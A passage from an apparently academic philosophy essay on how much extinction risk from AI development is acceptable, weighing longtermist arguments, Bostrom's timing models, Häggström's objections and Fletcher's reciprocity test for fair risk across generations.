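Parfit's best-known argument about extinction does not depend on anyone's claims. He compares peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody agrees that the smaller war is worse than peace and that the larger war is worse still. Moreno (2022) explains in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* that Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. After the smaller war, humanity could recover and have an immensely long future, which the larger war would destroy.

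*Essays on Longtermism* (2025) describes longtermism as the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks today. The view's best-known defence builds on Parfit's comparison.

1. Future people matter as much as people alive now.
2. Humanity could last a very long time, so the number of future people could be enormous.
3. The value of an outcome grows with the number of good lives in it.
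4. So even a small change in the chance of extinction has enormous expected value.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more, and consider a quadrillion more reasonable. With 100 trillion, a 1 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of a trillion lives, about 2,500 times the number of patients the project would save, so the project is plainly wrong on this test.

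Many people distrust multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers of lives. If there will be a quadrillion future people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 1,000 lives in expectation. Someone who relied only on this calculation would let 900 people drown to achieve that reduction, although it would almost certainly make no difference. Critics call this fanaticism. One response is to ignore outcomes below some probability, but *Mini summaries of GPI papers* describes a theory that does so and still strongly favours improving the far future. The objection also has little force when the risk is 1 percent, which few people would ignore before a flight or an operation.

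The size of the future is also disputed. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists overestimate the value of preventing extinction because they consider cumulative risk over all time instead of risk in a given period, ignore background risk from other sources, and neglect changes in population. To illustrate background risk, suppose that every later century has a 10 percent chance of extinction from some other cause. Humanity would then last about nine more centuries on average, and at present birth rates some 117 billion more people would be born, not 100 trillion. A 1 percent chance of losing them is still an expected loss of about 1.2 billion lives, roughly three times the number of patients saved. A higher background risk or a falling population could reverse the result.

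John Taurek objects to adding up gains and losses across people. In his example, five people each need a fifth of the supply of a drug, and a sixth, David, needs all of it. Asked whether it is better to save the five, Taurek replies, "Better for whom?" It is better for each of the five and worse for David, but the total is better for no one. Moreno concludes that people who agree with Taurek probably cannot support strong forms of longtermism, and should concentrate on the near and medium term. But Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues that because each person matters separately, the torture and death of five people is five times as bad as that of one, and anyone who denies this fails to give each victim her due.

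Taurek's view is hard to accept when the numbers are very unequal, but one can reject it without accepting longtermism. Someone might count the lives of people who will exist, as Chappell's argument requires, and still doubt that it is the same kind of loss when people never exist at all.

Impersonal value is the only one of these tests that gives never-born people substantial weight, which grows with their number. It also counts soon-to-be-born people, but they add little to the total. Later survivors may fare badly under this test. If humanity would fully recover, the expected loss from an even chance of killing 99 percent of people is about four billion lives, far less than the trillion expected from a 1 percent chance of extinction. Someone who only added up lives would choose the even chance, whatever the survivors had to live through.

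Anyone who judges the project this way also gives up Fletcher's original question, whether one person has treated another unfairly. The total does not depend on who creates the risk, who gains from it or who has agreed to it. A natural asteroid with a 1 percent chance of ending humanity would count as just as bad as the laboratory's project, although the asteroid would wrong nobody.

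## How counting future people changes the acceptable risk from AI

Besides starting the project now or cancelling it, the laboratory's staff could spend a few years making the system safer. Everyone would then face a smaller risk, but some patients would die waiting. Whether the delay is worth those deaths depends largely on whether the staff count future people among those who lose if everyone dies.

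In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) works through this choice for superintelligence. He does not define the term precisely, but he has in mind AI that could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only people alive today. This is unusual for him, because his earlier work on the huge number of people who might live in the future helped to found longtermism. He leaves the analysis that includes future people for another paper.

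### The surgery analogy

Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without it he may live several more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. Surgery might kill him at once, but if it works he gains many years in better health. Bostrom thinks people now alive are in a similar position. In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of those now alive will die within decades.

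A patient's death on the operating table differs from extinction because other people outlive the patient. In an interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, the journalist Steven Levy pointed out that after extinction there are "no more people being born". Bostrom replied that this had concerned him very much, but that his paper asked what would be best for the people who exist now.

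His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left, since world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy person in her early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

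(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *p* below about 97 percent.

According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, Bostrom offers no clinical evidence that people could live so long. The threshold would still be 80 percent if success gave people 200 years. But if success added only 20 years to the 40 that people already have, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below one in three. That threshold would rise to two in three if life after the launch were also twice as good.

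A girl born next year is not among the existing people Bostrom considers, but including her would hardly change the result. She can expect to live about 73 years without superintelligence, so launching it would raise her life expectancy at any risk below about 95 percent. Like people already alive, she could gain centuries if it succeeded. People living in 2500 could also gain, but only if humanity lasts until then, and they would lose very little if the launch came a few decades later.

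### Waiting for a safer system

In Bostrom's next model, researchers reduce the risk while people wait. Each person has a one-in-forty chance of dying each year before the launch, and the risk of extinction falls by a fixed proportion every year.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent and a year's research would cut it by a tenth, to 45 percent. Waiting that year makes the launch 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, but a woman alive now has a 2.5 percent chance of dying first. Since an immediate launch would have killed her half the time anyway, this lowers her chance of living through a successful launch by only about 1.25 points, so she should prefer to wait. As the risk falls, each further year of research removes less of it, and she loses more by dying early because the launch is more likely to succeed. The gain and the loss balance when the risk is about 19 percent.

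In general, Bostrom's model makes it best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a success (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 percent a year. If the risk is below the level the formula gives, waiting is not worthwhile. The table applies the formula to several rates of progress.

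| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Risk at which it is best to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50 percent | Wait if the risk starts at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None |
| 5 percent | 32 percent | 8.8 years | None |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 7.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
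| 90 percent | 1 percent | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

The waits are longest at moderate rates of progress. With very fast progress the system is soon safe enough, and with very slow progress people die waiting for little improvement.

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If the value of a year falls by 3 percent for each year of distance, the centuries after a success lose most of their value. Launching immediately is then better than never launching only if the risk is below about 44 percent, and the 9.4-year wait in the table becomes 11.3 years. However, if life after a success would be much better than life now, this discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

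Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so in another model Bostrom treats an extra year as worth less to someone who already has many. This lengthens the waits but doesn't change the general pattern.

Progress may not be steady either. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after the system exists, when they can study it directly and use it to help with their work. If so, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before putting the system into general use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can show how dangerous the system is, he thinks people should decide when to release it as the results come in, rather than fix a date in advance.

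Others disagree about when a pause does the most good. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a month's pause as most valuable at the start of the period of rapid AI progress. Its value then declines, and after about sixteen months a pause does more harm than good, because the models people already have are dangerous by then and there is little future risk left for new knowledge to prevent. The result can reverse if stronger models make safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects.

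The case for hurrying also depends on how fast people would die otherwise. Bostrom imagines that everyone becomes confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. Delaying fifty years for safety research would then cause about as many deaths among people now alive as a delay of less than ten years does today, so waiting fifty years might make sense. Some readers complained that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is.

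Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military projects or become a permanent ban. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether AI systems have moral status.

### A year's delay measured in deaths

A simpler calculation shows what difference future people make. Suppose a successful system would end ordinary mortality at launch. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would then mean about 62 million more deaths. If the only benefit of the delay is a lower chance of extinction, the delay is worthwhile when the reduction in that chance, multiplied by the number of people extinction would deprive of life, is more than 62 million.

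| People counted | Number | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive | 8.2 billion | 0.76 percentage points |
| The living and 1.3 billion soon-to-be-born people | 9.5 billion | 0.65 percentage points |
| All potential people | 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) | About 6 in a billion |

The 1.3 billion figure is the earlier estimate of births in the ten years between a decision and a disaster. The 10 quadrillion figure is Bostrom's estimate, which Häggström describes as conservative, of how many people could still live on this planet.

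According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), median forecasts of the chance that superintelligence causes human extinction are often around 5 percent. Suppose a year's delay for research would reduce that to 4.3 percent. This 0.7-point cut would not justify the delay if only living people count, but it would if soon-to-be-born people count as well. Counting soon-to-be-born people changes the answer only in fairly close cases, while counting everyone who might ever live changes it in almost all cases. If they all count, cutting the risk by one in a million would justify a hundred-year delay and the loss of 6.2 billion lives. Bostrom accepts this kind of result in principle, recalling that his 2003 paper showed that, if future people count, even very long delays can be best when they make extinction less likely.

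The first row is also less favourable to a quick launch than Bostrom's own models. He uses a yearly death rate of one in forty, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. He chose that rate because it gives the right average remaining life expectancy. But most people alive today are young enough to have a low risk of dying this year, and their risk will rise as they age. His models therefore exaggerate the harm from waiting a year or two and understate the harm from the later years of a long delay.

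No real system would end all deaths on the day of its launch, as the calculation assumes. If it prevented only half of them, each figure in the last column would halve. The second row includes some 630 million people who would die of other causes before a disaster ten years away, and removing them brings the figure back up to about 0.70 points. All three rows treat an 85-year-old who dies during the delay as losing as much as a child who dies in the disaster. That is reasonable if both would otherwise have lived for centuries, but not if success adds only a few years. The calculation also leaves out disasters that some people survive, who creates the risk, and whether anyone has a claim against it.

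The last row makes an even larger assumption, that a person who never exists loses as much as a person who dies. Someone who rejects it, as Finneron-Burns would, should stop at the second row. Other people object to basing decisions on such distant totals. According to *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, almost nobody would accept a catastrophic war in the coming decades for the sake of benefits calculated over the next billion years, since nobody can predict that far ahead. The effects of extinction are easier to predict in one respect, because it would certainly leave nobody alive in 2500. But nobody can tell whether a year's pause would lower the chance of extinction by six in a billion or raise it by the same amount.

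Delaying the launch might raise the overall risk of extinction. People would still face nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI systems already in use during the delay, and Bostrom thinks a safe superintelligence could protect them from many of these dangers. Counting 10 quadrillion people gives enormous weight to those dangers too. If a year's delay lowered the risk from the launch by 0.1 points but added 0.2 points of risk from other sources, launching sooner would be better on the last row's figures. Counting future people therefore favours whichever course makes extinction least likely overall, which may not be the slower one.

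The acceptable risk also depends on whether waiting is possible. If superintelligence could arrive only now or never, someone who cared about the total amount of good in the future might still accept a considerable risk, provided that success would make all later lives far better. When people can wait, they can have most of that better future a little later and with less danger. Delay therefore looks like a small loss once future people count, although people alive now can miss the benefits altogether.

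### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving readers the bold message that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence, while leaving himself the defence that he only worked out what follows from a person-affecting view. Häggström thinks Bostrom should answer for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave future generations for later. Bostrom does state the restriction openly in his subtitle, which refers to "existing people". But he also writes, without any such condition, that building superintelligence is more like surgery than Russian roulette, so Häggström's complaint has some basis.

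Häggström also denies that the model captures what living people want. He cares about future generations, but the model assigns no value to that concern. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. He suggests that it roughly cancels out, because the old want AI delayed for their grandchildren's sake and the young want a quick cure for their grandparents. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent.

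Even a small concern for later generations greatly lowers the acceptable risk. In the 5 percent row of the earlier table, with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best time to launch is after 8.8 years, when the remaining risk of extinction is 32 percent. People alive at the start can then expect about 774 more years on average. One reader of the paper tried an adjustment in which these people would give up a tenth of that for the sake of everyone who might come later. They could then wait almost 22 years, by which time the risk would have halved to about 16 percent, and still expect nearly 700 more years on average.

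Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that *p* could also stand for the share of the population expected to die. A launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone then scores the same as one that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find the second launch monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations has a reason to prefer it to the first, because the surviving 3 percent could have descendants. So if the second launch is unacceptable, the first seems unacceptable too.

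Bostrom replied first that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He also said that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were the same. Some people, he added, care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and the second launch would give a few people centuries of life and the rest nothing.

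The first answer is fair to the paper, but the objection also applies, with a smaller number, to the later models, in which launching at a 32 percent risk scores the same as a launch that is certain to kill 32 percent of people. The second answer relies on a moral difference that the models leave out. Deliberately killing people is surely worse than endangering them, but those who launch a dangerous system are also doing something to other people, not merely letting something happen. If it matters morally how deaths come about, as Smith's gunman example suggests, this counts against the risky launch too, though less strongly than against the killing.

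One critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned as the model does. Suppose a physician in 1600 had discovered a potion with a one-in-ten chance of giving everyone alive another 1,400 years and a nine-in-ten chance of killing them all. People who took it would have lived an average of 140 more years, far more than anyone then had left, so the simplest model would have favoured the potion. If several generations in a row had taken that gamble, humanity would almost certainly have ended long ago. English's savings rule has a similar problem, except that the model leaves out the people who never come into existence from the start.

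Bostrom had already told another reader that he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where different theories share influence, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He replied to the critic that governments act more as if they were trying to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The critic pointed out that governments also plan for nuclear waste and climate change over many decades, and that few politicians would be indifferent if everybody became infertile. Both observations seem right, and they suggest that most people's concern for the future lies somewhere between the first and last rows of the table, but they don't show where it ought to lie.

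### Acceptable risk over successive models

Some people simply state the risk they would accept. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why he is not fully convinced that an AI with the wrong goals will sooner or later kill everyone. According to Häggström, Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and puts his own at 2 percent.

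Aaronson argues that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2 percent risk. This reason still works when future people count, because they too need humanity to survive those threats. If advanced AI removed a 3 percent chance of extinction from other causes but added a 2 percent chance of its own, humanity would be more likely to survive. Bostrom's main reason, longer lives for the present generation, is much weaker once future people count. But Aaronson's argument requires showing that the other threats are that large and that only advanced AI can reduce them in time, which is hard to do.

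Häggström places the acceptable risk far above 10⁻³⁰, a chance too small to worry about, and far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages, but he gives no exact figure. Others would put the present risk lower, but he thinks developers must show that it is small before they release anything. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. Counting 10 quadrillion potential people instead would make it 10 billion. He does not rely on the second figure, partly because he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. He has also come to think that arguing about people a million years from now is an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone alive by 2030.

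Häggström warns mainly against applying a figure like 2 percent to one model at a time. If OpenAI may accept a 2 percent risk for one version of GPT, it could presumably accept the same for the next, and other companies could do so for theirs. If the risks are independent, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. To keep their total risk at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700. The risks may not be fully independent, since a model that turns out to be harmless is some evidence that a similar one will be too. But that is much less reassuring if each model is considerably more capable than the one before. The releases would also take years, so the later ones would endanger children not yet born when the first company decided 2 percent was acceptable.

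## Two arguments about reciprocity and AI extinction risk

Häggström objects to the AI companies' conduct because it endangers living people who have not agreed to it. Other critics don't rely on reciprocity either. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law obliges states to regulate AI that might end humanity. They derive this duty from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious and irreversible harm. *Principles for the AGI Race*, a LessWrong forum post, includes the rule that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". The law professor Gabriel Weil comes closest to Fletcher. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing the most advanced AI with blasting or keeping a tiger, where the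 law makes people pay for injuries however careful they were.

None of these arguments relies on the fact that people not yet born cannot endanger AI developers in return. One can build two opposed arguments on that fact, using Fletcher's test and the theories of justice between generations, but nobody seems to have defended either for AI.

The wrong-test argument runs as follows.

1. A test cannot settle whether a risk is fair if it leaves out most of the people the risk affects.
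2. Tests of reciprocity compare what people can do to one another.
3. People not yet born can do nothing to anyone who is alive when a laboratory takes a risk.
4. So tests of reciprocity leave out people not yet born.
5. Most of the people affected by an extinction-level risk from AI are not yet born.
6. So tests of reciprocity cannot settle whether that risk is fair.

The extreme-case argument starts from equal security and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

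1. Everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security from risk.
2. A nonreciprocal risk infringes this right, and the infringement is worse the greater the harm and the less its bearer imposes in return.
3. People not yet born impose no risk on AI developers.
4. No risk threatens them with a greater harm than extinction.
5. So an extinction-level risk from AI infringes equal security as badly as any risk could.

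Step 4 of the wrong-test argument does not follow if the test is Fletcher's, because only mutual-advantage theory excludes people for being unable to return anything. A defender could reply that the test leaves out people who are never born because they bear no risk, at least on the ordinary understanding of harm. But then she must show that extinction "affects" people who never exist. Anyone who denies this will count only people like the girl born next year as affected, and Fletcher's test covers all of them.

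The extreme-case argument has a similar weakness at step 4, since extinction would kill the girl but do nothing to people who never exist. It is also unclear why the girl's case is extreme. She faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, but so might a child who lives beside a chemical works. Fletcher compares people two at a time, so the eight billion others who would die with the girl do not make the comparison between her and the staff more unequal. A defender can plausibly add that wronging many people is worse than wronging one, but that isn't part of Fletcher's test.

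The extreme-case argument offers a reply to a common defence of AI development. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Decker points out that we also risk other people's lives when we drive to work or give someone the flu, so people who object to AI merely because it might kill others can be accused of hypocrisy. A follower of Fletcher can answer that drivers accept the same danger from one another, and that people who meet can all infect each other, whereas the laboratory's neighbours run no dangerous projects of their own. But this reply works only among people alive at the same time. Decker adds that someone playing outside might catch a disease that ends humanity, and nobody born later can return that risk, however small.

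### The risk each generation inherits

Every act that endangers future generations is nonreciprocal. A town that builds a dam endangers the people who will live below it in 2200, and they cannot endanger the builders, so the ratio between the two risks is infinite whether the dam's chance of bursting is one in a billion or one in two. If all such acts are unfair, calling the laboratory's project unfair tells us very little about it. A defender of the extreme-case argument therefore needs a baseline for how much danger people may fairly leave to their successors.

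Fletcher explains strict liability by measuring a risk against the ordinary background risks of the community, as he does with Rylands's reservoir in a mining district. For risks between generations, the background could be the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions. Our ancestors lived with that chance, and a generation that adds nothing significant to it leaves its successors about as secure as it was.

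Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate how high the natural risk of human extinction could be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so they are almost certain that the real figure is lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have been about one in ten, so the real figure is likely to be below that too. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years, so by the same reasoning its yearly chance of natural extinction is likely to be below 1 in 870,000.

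Survivors will always find that their species has survived, which is also why later people's approval of a gamble proves so little. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors test whether this biases their estimate of the natural extinction risk. Suppose a species needs a lucky step, such as the invention of language, before it can study its own past. If natural extinction were very common, the few species that reached this stage would mostly have reached it early and would find that they had a short history. A long history is therefore still good evidence that the risk is low. In their model, this effect less than doubles their upper bounds on the risk, however rare the lucky step is. The bounds could be badly wrong if the step always took almost exactly as long as humanity has existed, but the researchers consider that implausible.

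The next table divides several chances of extinction from AI by these yearly bounds to show how many years of natural risk would equal each chance.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | Natural risk of 1 in 14,000 a year | Natural risk of 1 in 87,000 a year | Natural risk of 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the laboratory's first estimate) | 14 years | 87 years | 870 years |
| 2 percent (Aaronson's limit) | 280 years | 1,740 years | 17,400 years |
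| 10 percent | 1,400 years | 8,700 years | 87,000 years |

Because the bounds are maximums, the true numbers of years are probably larger. Under any of these bounds, the laboratory's project adds far more than a trivial amount to the background risk.

Published estimates of the danger from AI are often near the bottom row or beyond it, though most of them cover more than extinction. Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one-in-ten chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, a category that includes some outcomes people would survive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 50 percent, based on his remark that he was "kind of 50-50" about finding a good way forward. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and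 25 percent, counting misuse by people as well as failures of the AI itself. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a one-in-ten chance to extinction or something equally bad. They add that many leading researchers consider such outcomes highly unlikely. An estimate of one in ten million would be well within the background.

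The baseline also has problems. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention a caution from the researcher Seth Baum that the long record doesn't show how ancient threats might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. Scattered bands of hunters survived eruptions that might do more damage to cities that import their food.

It is also hard to decide which inherited risks to include in the baseline. People born since 1945 have inherited risks from nuclear weapons as well as asteroids. If the baseline includes every inherited risk, a reckless generation raises the limit for all its successors, much as wasteful ancestors lower the standard in descending reciprocity. If it includes only natural risks, the living may have exceeded it before anyone built a dangerous AI system. The natural baseline is better for the extreme-case argument, since one generation's wrongdoing shouldn't permit the next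 to impose more risk.

Natural risks do not entitle people to impose similar ones either. A hiker who might be struck by lightning has not allowed anyone else to expose her to an equal danger. The natural risk is more useful as a measure of size, because a risk that is negligible beside it is too small to make anyone's security noticeably unequal. The dam probably passes this test, since it is very unlikely to end humanity. The engineer's design fails because, although it is harmless until 2510, it has an even chance of killing everyone that year, which is at least 7,000 times the natural risk.

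Developers might say that AI will remove other dangers and so leave later people safer overall. Protection from natural disasters could not offset a 2 percent risk within a century, because even the highest of the three bounds puts natural risk at only about 0.7 percent over that time. Protection from human-made dangers might. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, Ord puts the chance of extinction from engineered diseases this century as high as 1 in 30, and AI would have to remove 60 percent of that danger to offset a 2 percent risk of its own. But other researchers they cite call the danger extremely low, and the LessWrong post *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* describes the risk of literal extinction from anything but AI as vanishingly small for the foreseeable future. If so, there is almost no other extinction risk for AI to remove.

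The natural rate of extinction also doesn't help us judge harms that people survive. To judge the harm to the boy born among ruins in 2090, we need some other baseline, such as a minimum standard of living.

### Compensation after extinction

Fletcher lets people impose nonreciprocal risks as long as they compensate those they injure, which nobody could do after extinction.

A defender of the wrong-test argument can take this as evidence that Fletcher's theory was never meant for such a risk. He asked who should bear a loss after an accident, which presupposes that someone survives to bear it. A defender of the extreme-case argument can reply that Fletcher's permission came with a condition, and that if nobody can meet it, the laboratory may not run the risk.

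This reply rules out too much. Someone killed by a falling aircraft receives no compensation either, yet Fletcher doesn't want to ban flying. His rule could at least give money to the victim's family, which would be impossible after extinction. But if two crashes would each kill two hundred villagers, and only the victims of the first would have surviving relatives, it would be odd to say that the airline may run the first risk but not the second. If extinction is worse than other disasters, the reason does not seem to be that nobody would be left to compensate.

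Compensation matters more for its effect on the people who create the risk. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. But an ordinary company can only lose what it owns. If a company worth $100 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, most victims go unpaid, and the company has no more reason to avoid $5 trillion of damage than $100 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the leading companies should together pay whatever one of them cannot. Friedman borrowed the idea from the state associations in which insurers cover one another's failures (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

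These proposals could help later survivors, and precautions against a disaster that kills a million people may also make extinction less likely. But the amount a company could have to pay rises as a disaster gets worse, then falls as courts and claimants disappear, and reaches zero at extinction. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds liability after the event inadequate for other reasons. The prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing dangers that society depends on them to discover. He wants government bodies or independent experts to make sure beforehand that developers are doing this work.

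A remedy could also come before the disaster. Hurd argued that Fletcher ought to tax risks instead of waiting for harms, and extinction makes her suggestion look more attractive, because payments in advance could in principle reach everybody the disaster would kill. The girl could receive her payment at birth, and if the disaster came when she was six, the money might at least have given her a more comfortable childhood. But if each living person wanted $5,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, paying all eight billion would take $40 trillion, which no laboratory has. Payment would also reduce the unfairness without replacing the girl's agreement, since she would have had no chance to refuse. If a man takes my car and leaves a fair price on the drive, he has not bought it from me.

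### Rival laboratories

Suppose a second laboratory starts a similar project, and each project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. The two staffs now endanger each other about equally. On Fletcher's test these risks are reciprocal, like those among his careless drivers, and neither staff can complain of unequal treatment by the other. Everyone else faces a risk of about two in a thousand and imposes none on either laboratory.

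A laboratory therefore cannot justify the risk it imposes on a bystander by pointing to its rival. Two men racing cars through a town may have no complaint against each other, but both endanger the people on the pavement. Many bystanders are customers, but this does not help the laboratory's case much. Suppose a woman pays a laboratory $240 a year towards a project that costs $10 billion. If her share of responsibility for the danger is proportional to her payment, she imposes a risk of about 2 in 100 billion on each member of staff and bears a risk about 40 million times greater.

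Even between the laboratories, a reciprocal risk need not be sensible. Hurd gives the example of speeding on California's freeways, which is so common that the risks may well even out, although it does more harm than good. The same could be true of a race to build AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, believes that the self-interest of countries and corporations is driving a dangerous race for more capable systems, without adequate methods or institutions for controlling the worst risks. Each laboratory might prefer that neither built the system, just as both factory owners would have preferred a clean lake.

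The staff of rival laboratories already share the danger of death, but according to Bengio the race continues. Friedman hopes to change this by giving the companies a financial reason to monitor one another. A company that might have to pay for a rival's disaster would want to know how carefully the rival was working. Such monitoring might reduce the risk to bystanders, but it would not make that risk reciprocal.

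A laboratory could also claim that the race forces it to launch now, because a rival is about to launch something worse. Fletcher would excuse a pilot who crashed after taking off because it was his only way to escape some danger. But this excuse covers people caught in an unexpected emergency, and the laboratories entered the race knowing the dangers. If launching really did halve everyone's risk, that would be a good reason to launch. But the reason would be the benefit to the people in danger, and it would apply just as well if the rival's risk were not reciprocal.

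As the number of laboratories grows, so does the share of living people who have no complaint under Fletcher's test. A hundred laboratories, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of ending humanity, would together have almost a 10 percent chance of doing so. If everyone on Earth worked for one of them, no living person would have a complaint under the test, even though the danger would be at its greatest.

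### If everyone alive agreed

Suppose that everyone alive understands the laboratory's project and freely agrees to it, with parents deciding for young children. Everyone faces the same risk and expects the same benefits. Häggström's objection about consent no longer applies, and no living person can complain that others are safer. Unless the dead can be wronged, as Kaczmarek and Beard argue they can, any remaining complaint belongs to people not yet born, and who they are depends on when the disaster would come.

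| Possible disaster | People it could harm who were not alive to agree | Result of Fletcher's test |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies almost immediately | None | No nonreciprocal risk |
| Everyone dies ten years later | About 1.3 billion people born in the meantime | Nonreciprocal risk to each of them |
| Everyone dies in 2510 | Everyone alive in 2510 | Nonreciprocal risk to each of them |
| Some people survive in ruins | Everyone born into the ruins | Nonreciprocal risk, if the non-identity problem has a solution |

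In the second row, the girl has the same complaint as before, since the living can give up their own security but not hers. Her complaint might still have an answer. On Bostrom's model she gains centuries of life if the project succeeds, so a guardian who cared only about her might accept the risk. The agreement of everyone alive would add nothing to that reason.

The gamble in the first row is not unfair by Fletcher's test, but philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong for some other reason. Finneron-Burns would presumably say it is not, since the living have accepted the risk and no one else dies. Torres notes that the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", although he saw nothing obviously wrong with an individual's celibacy. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that human beings are the only creatures known to be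 capable of moral responsibility, so morality would vanish with them. Sidgwick and Jonas could therefore condemn the gamble without saying that it is unfair *to* anybody. Anyone who thinks it is unfair to the people who would have been born has to accept that never-born people have claims, as Beard and Kaczmarek do.

This is awkward for the extreme-case argument. If all eight billion people alive agreed, which nobody expects, the number of people treated unfairly would depend on the delay before the disaster, because each further year would add people who never agreed and would be killed. Immediate extinction ends humanity just as completely, and sooner, but on Fletcher's test it is the only disaster in the table that treats no one unfairly. It also suits the wrong-test argument best, because the test leaves out nearly everything that might be wrong with such an extinction.

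### Protection without reciprocity

A middle position accepts part of each argument. On this view, others can owe people protection even if those people don't or can't impose risks in return, and reciprocity is only one of the reasons that can make it acceptable to endanger them.

1. Anyone whom an act may harm has a claim to protection, whatever she can do in return.
2. Someone who imposes a similar risk on others, and gains a similar freedom from doing so, cannot complain of theirs.
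3. People not yet born impose no risk on the living, so the living cannot use this defence against them.
4. So anyone who endangers people not yet born needs some other justification.

Fletcher's own view is quite close to this. In his examples, a householder does nothing to earn her security, and drivers lose their claims against one another only by waiving them.

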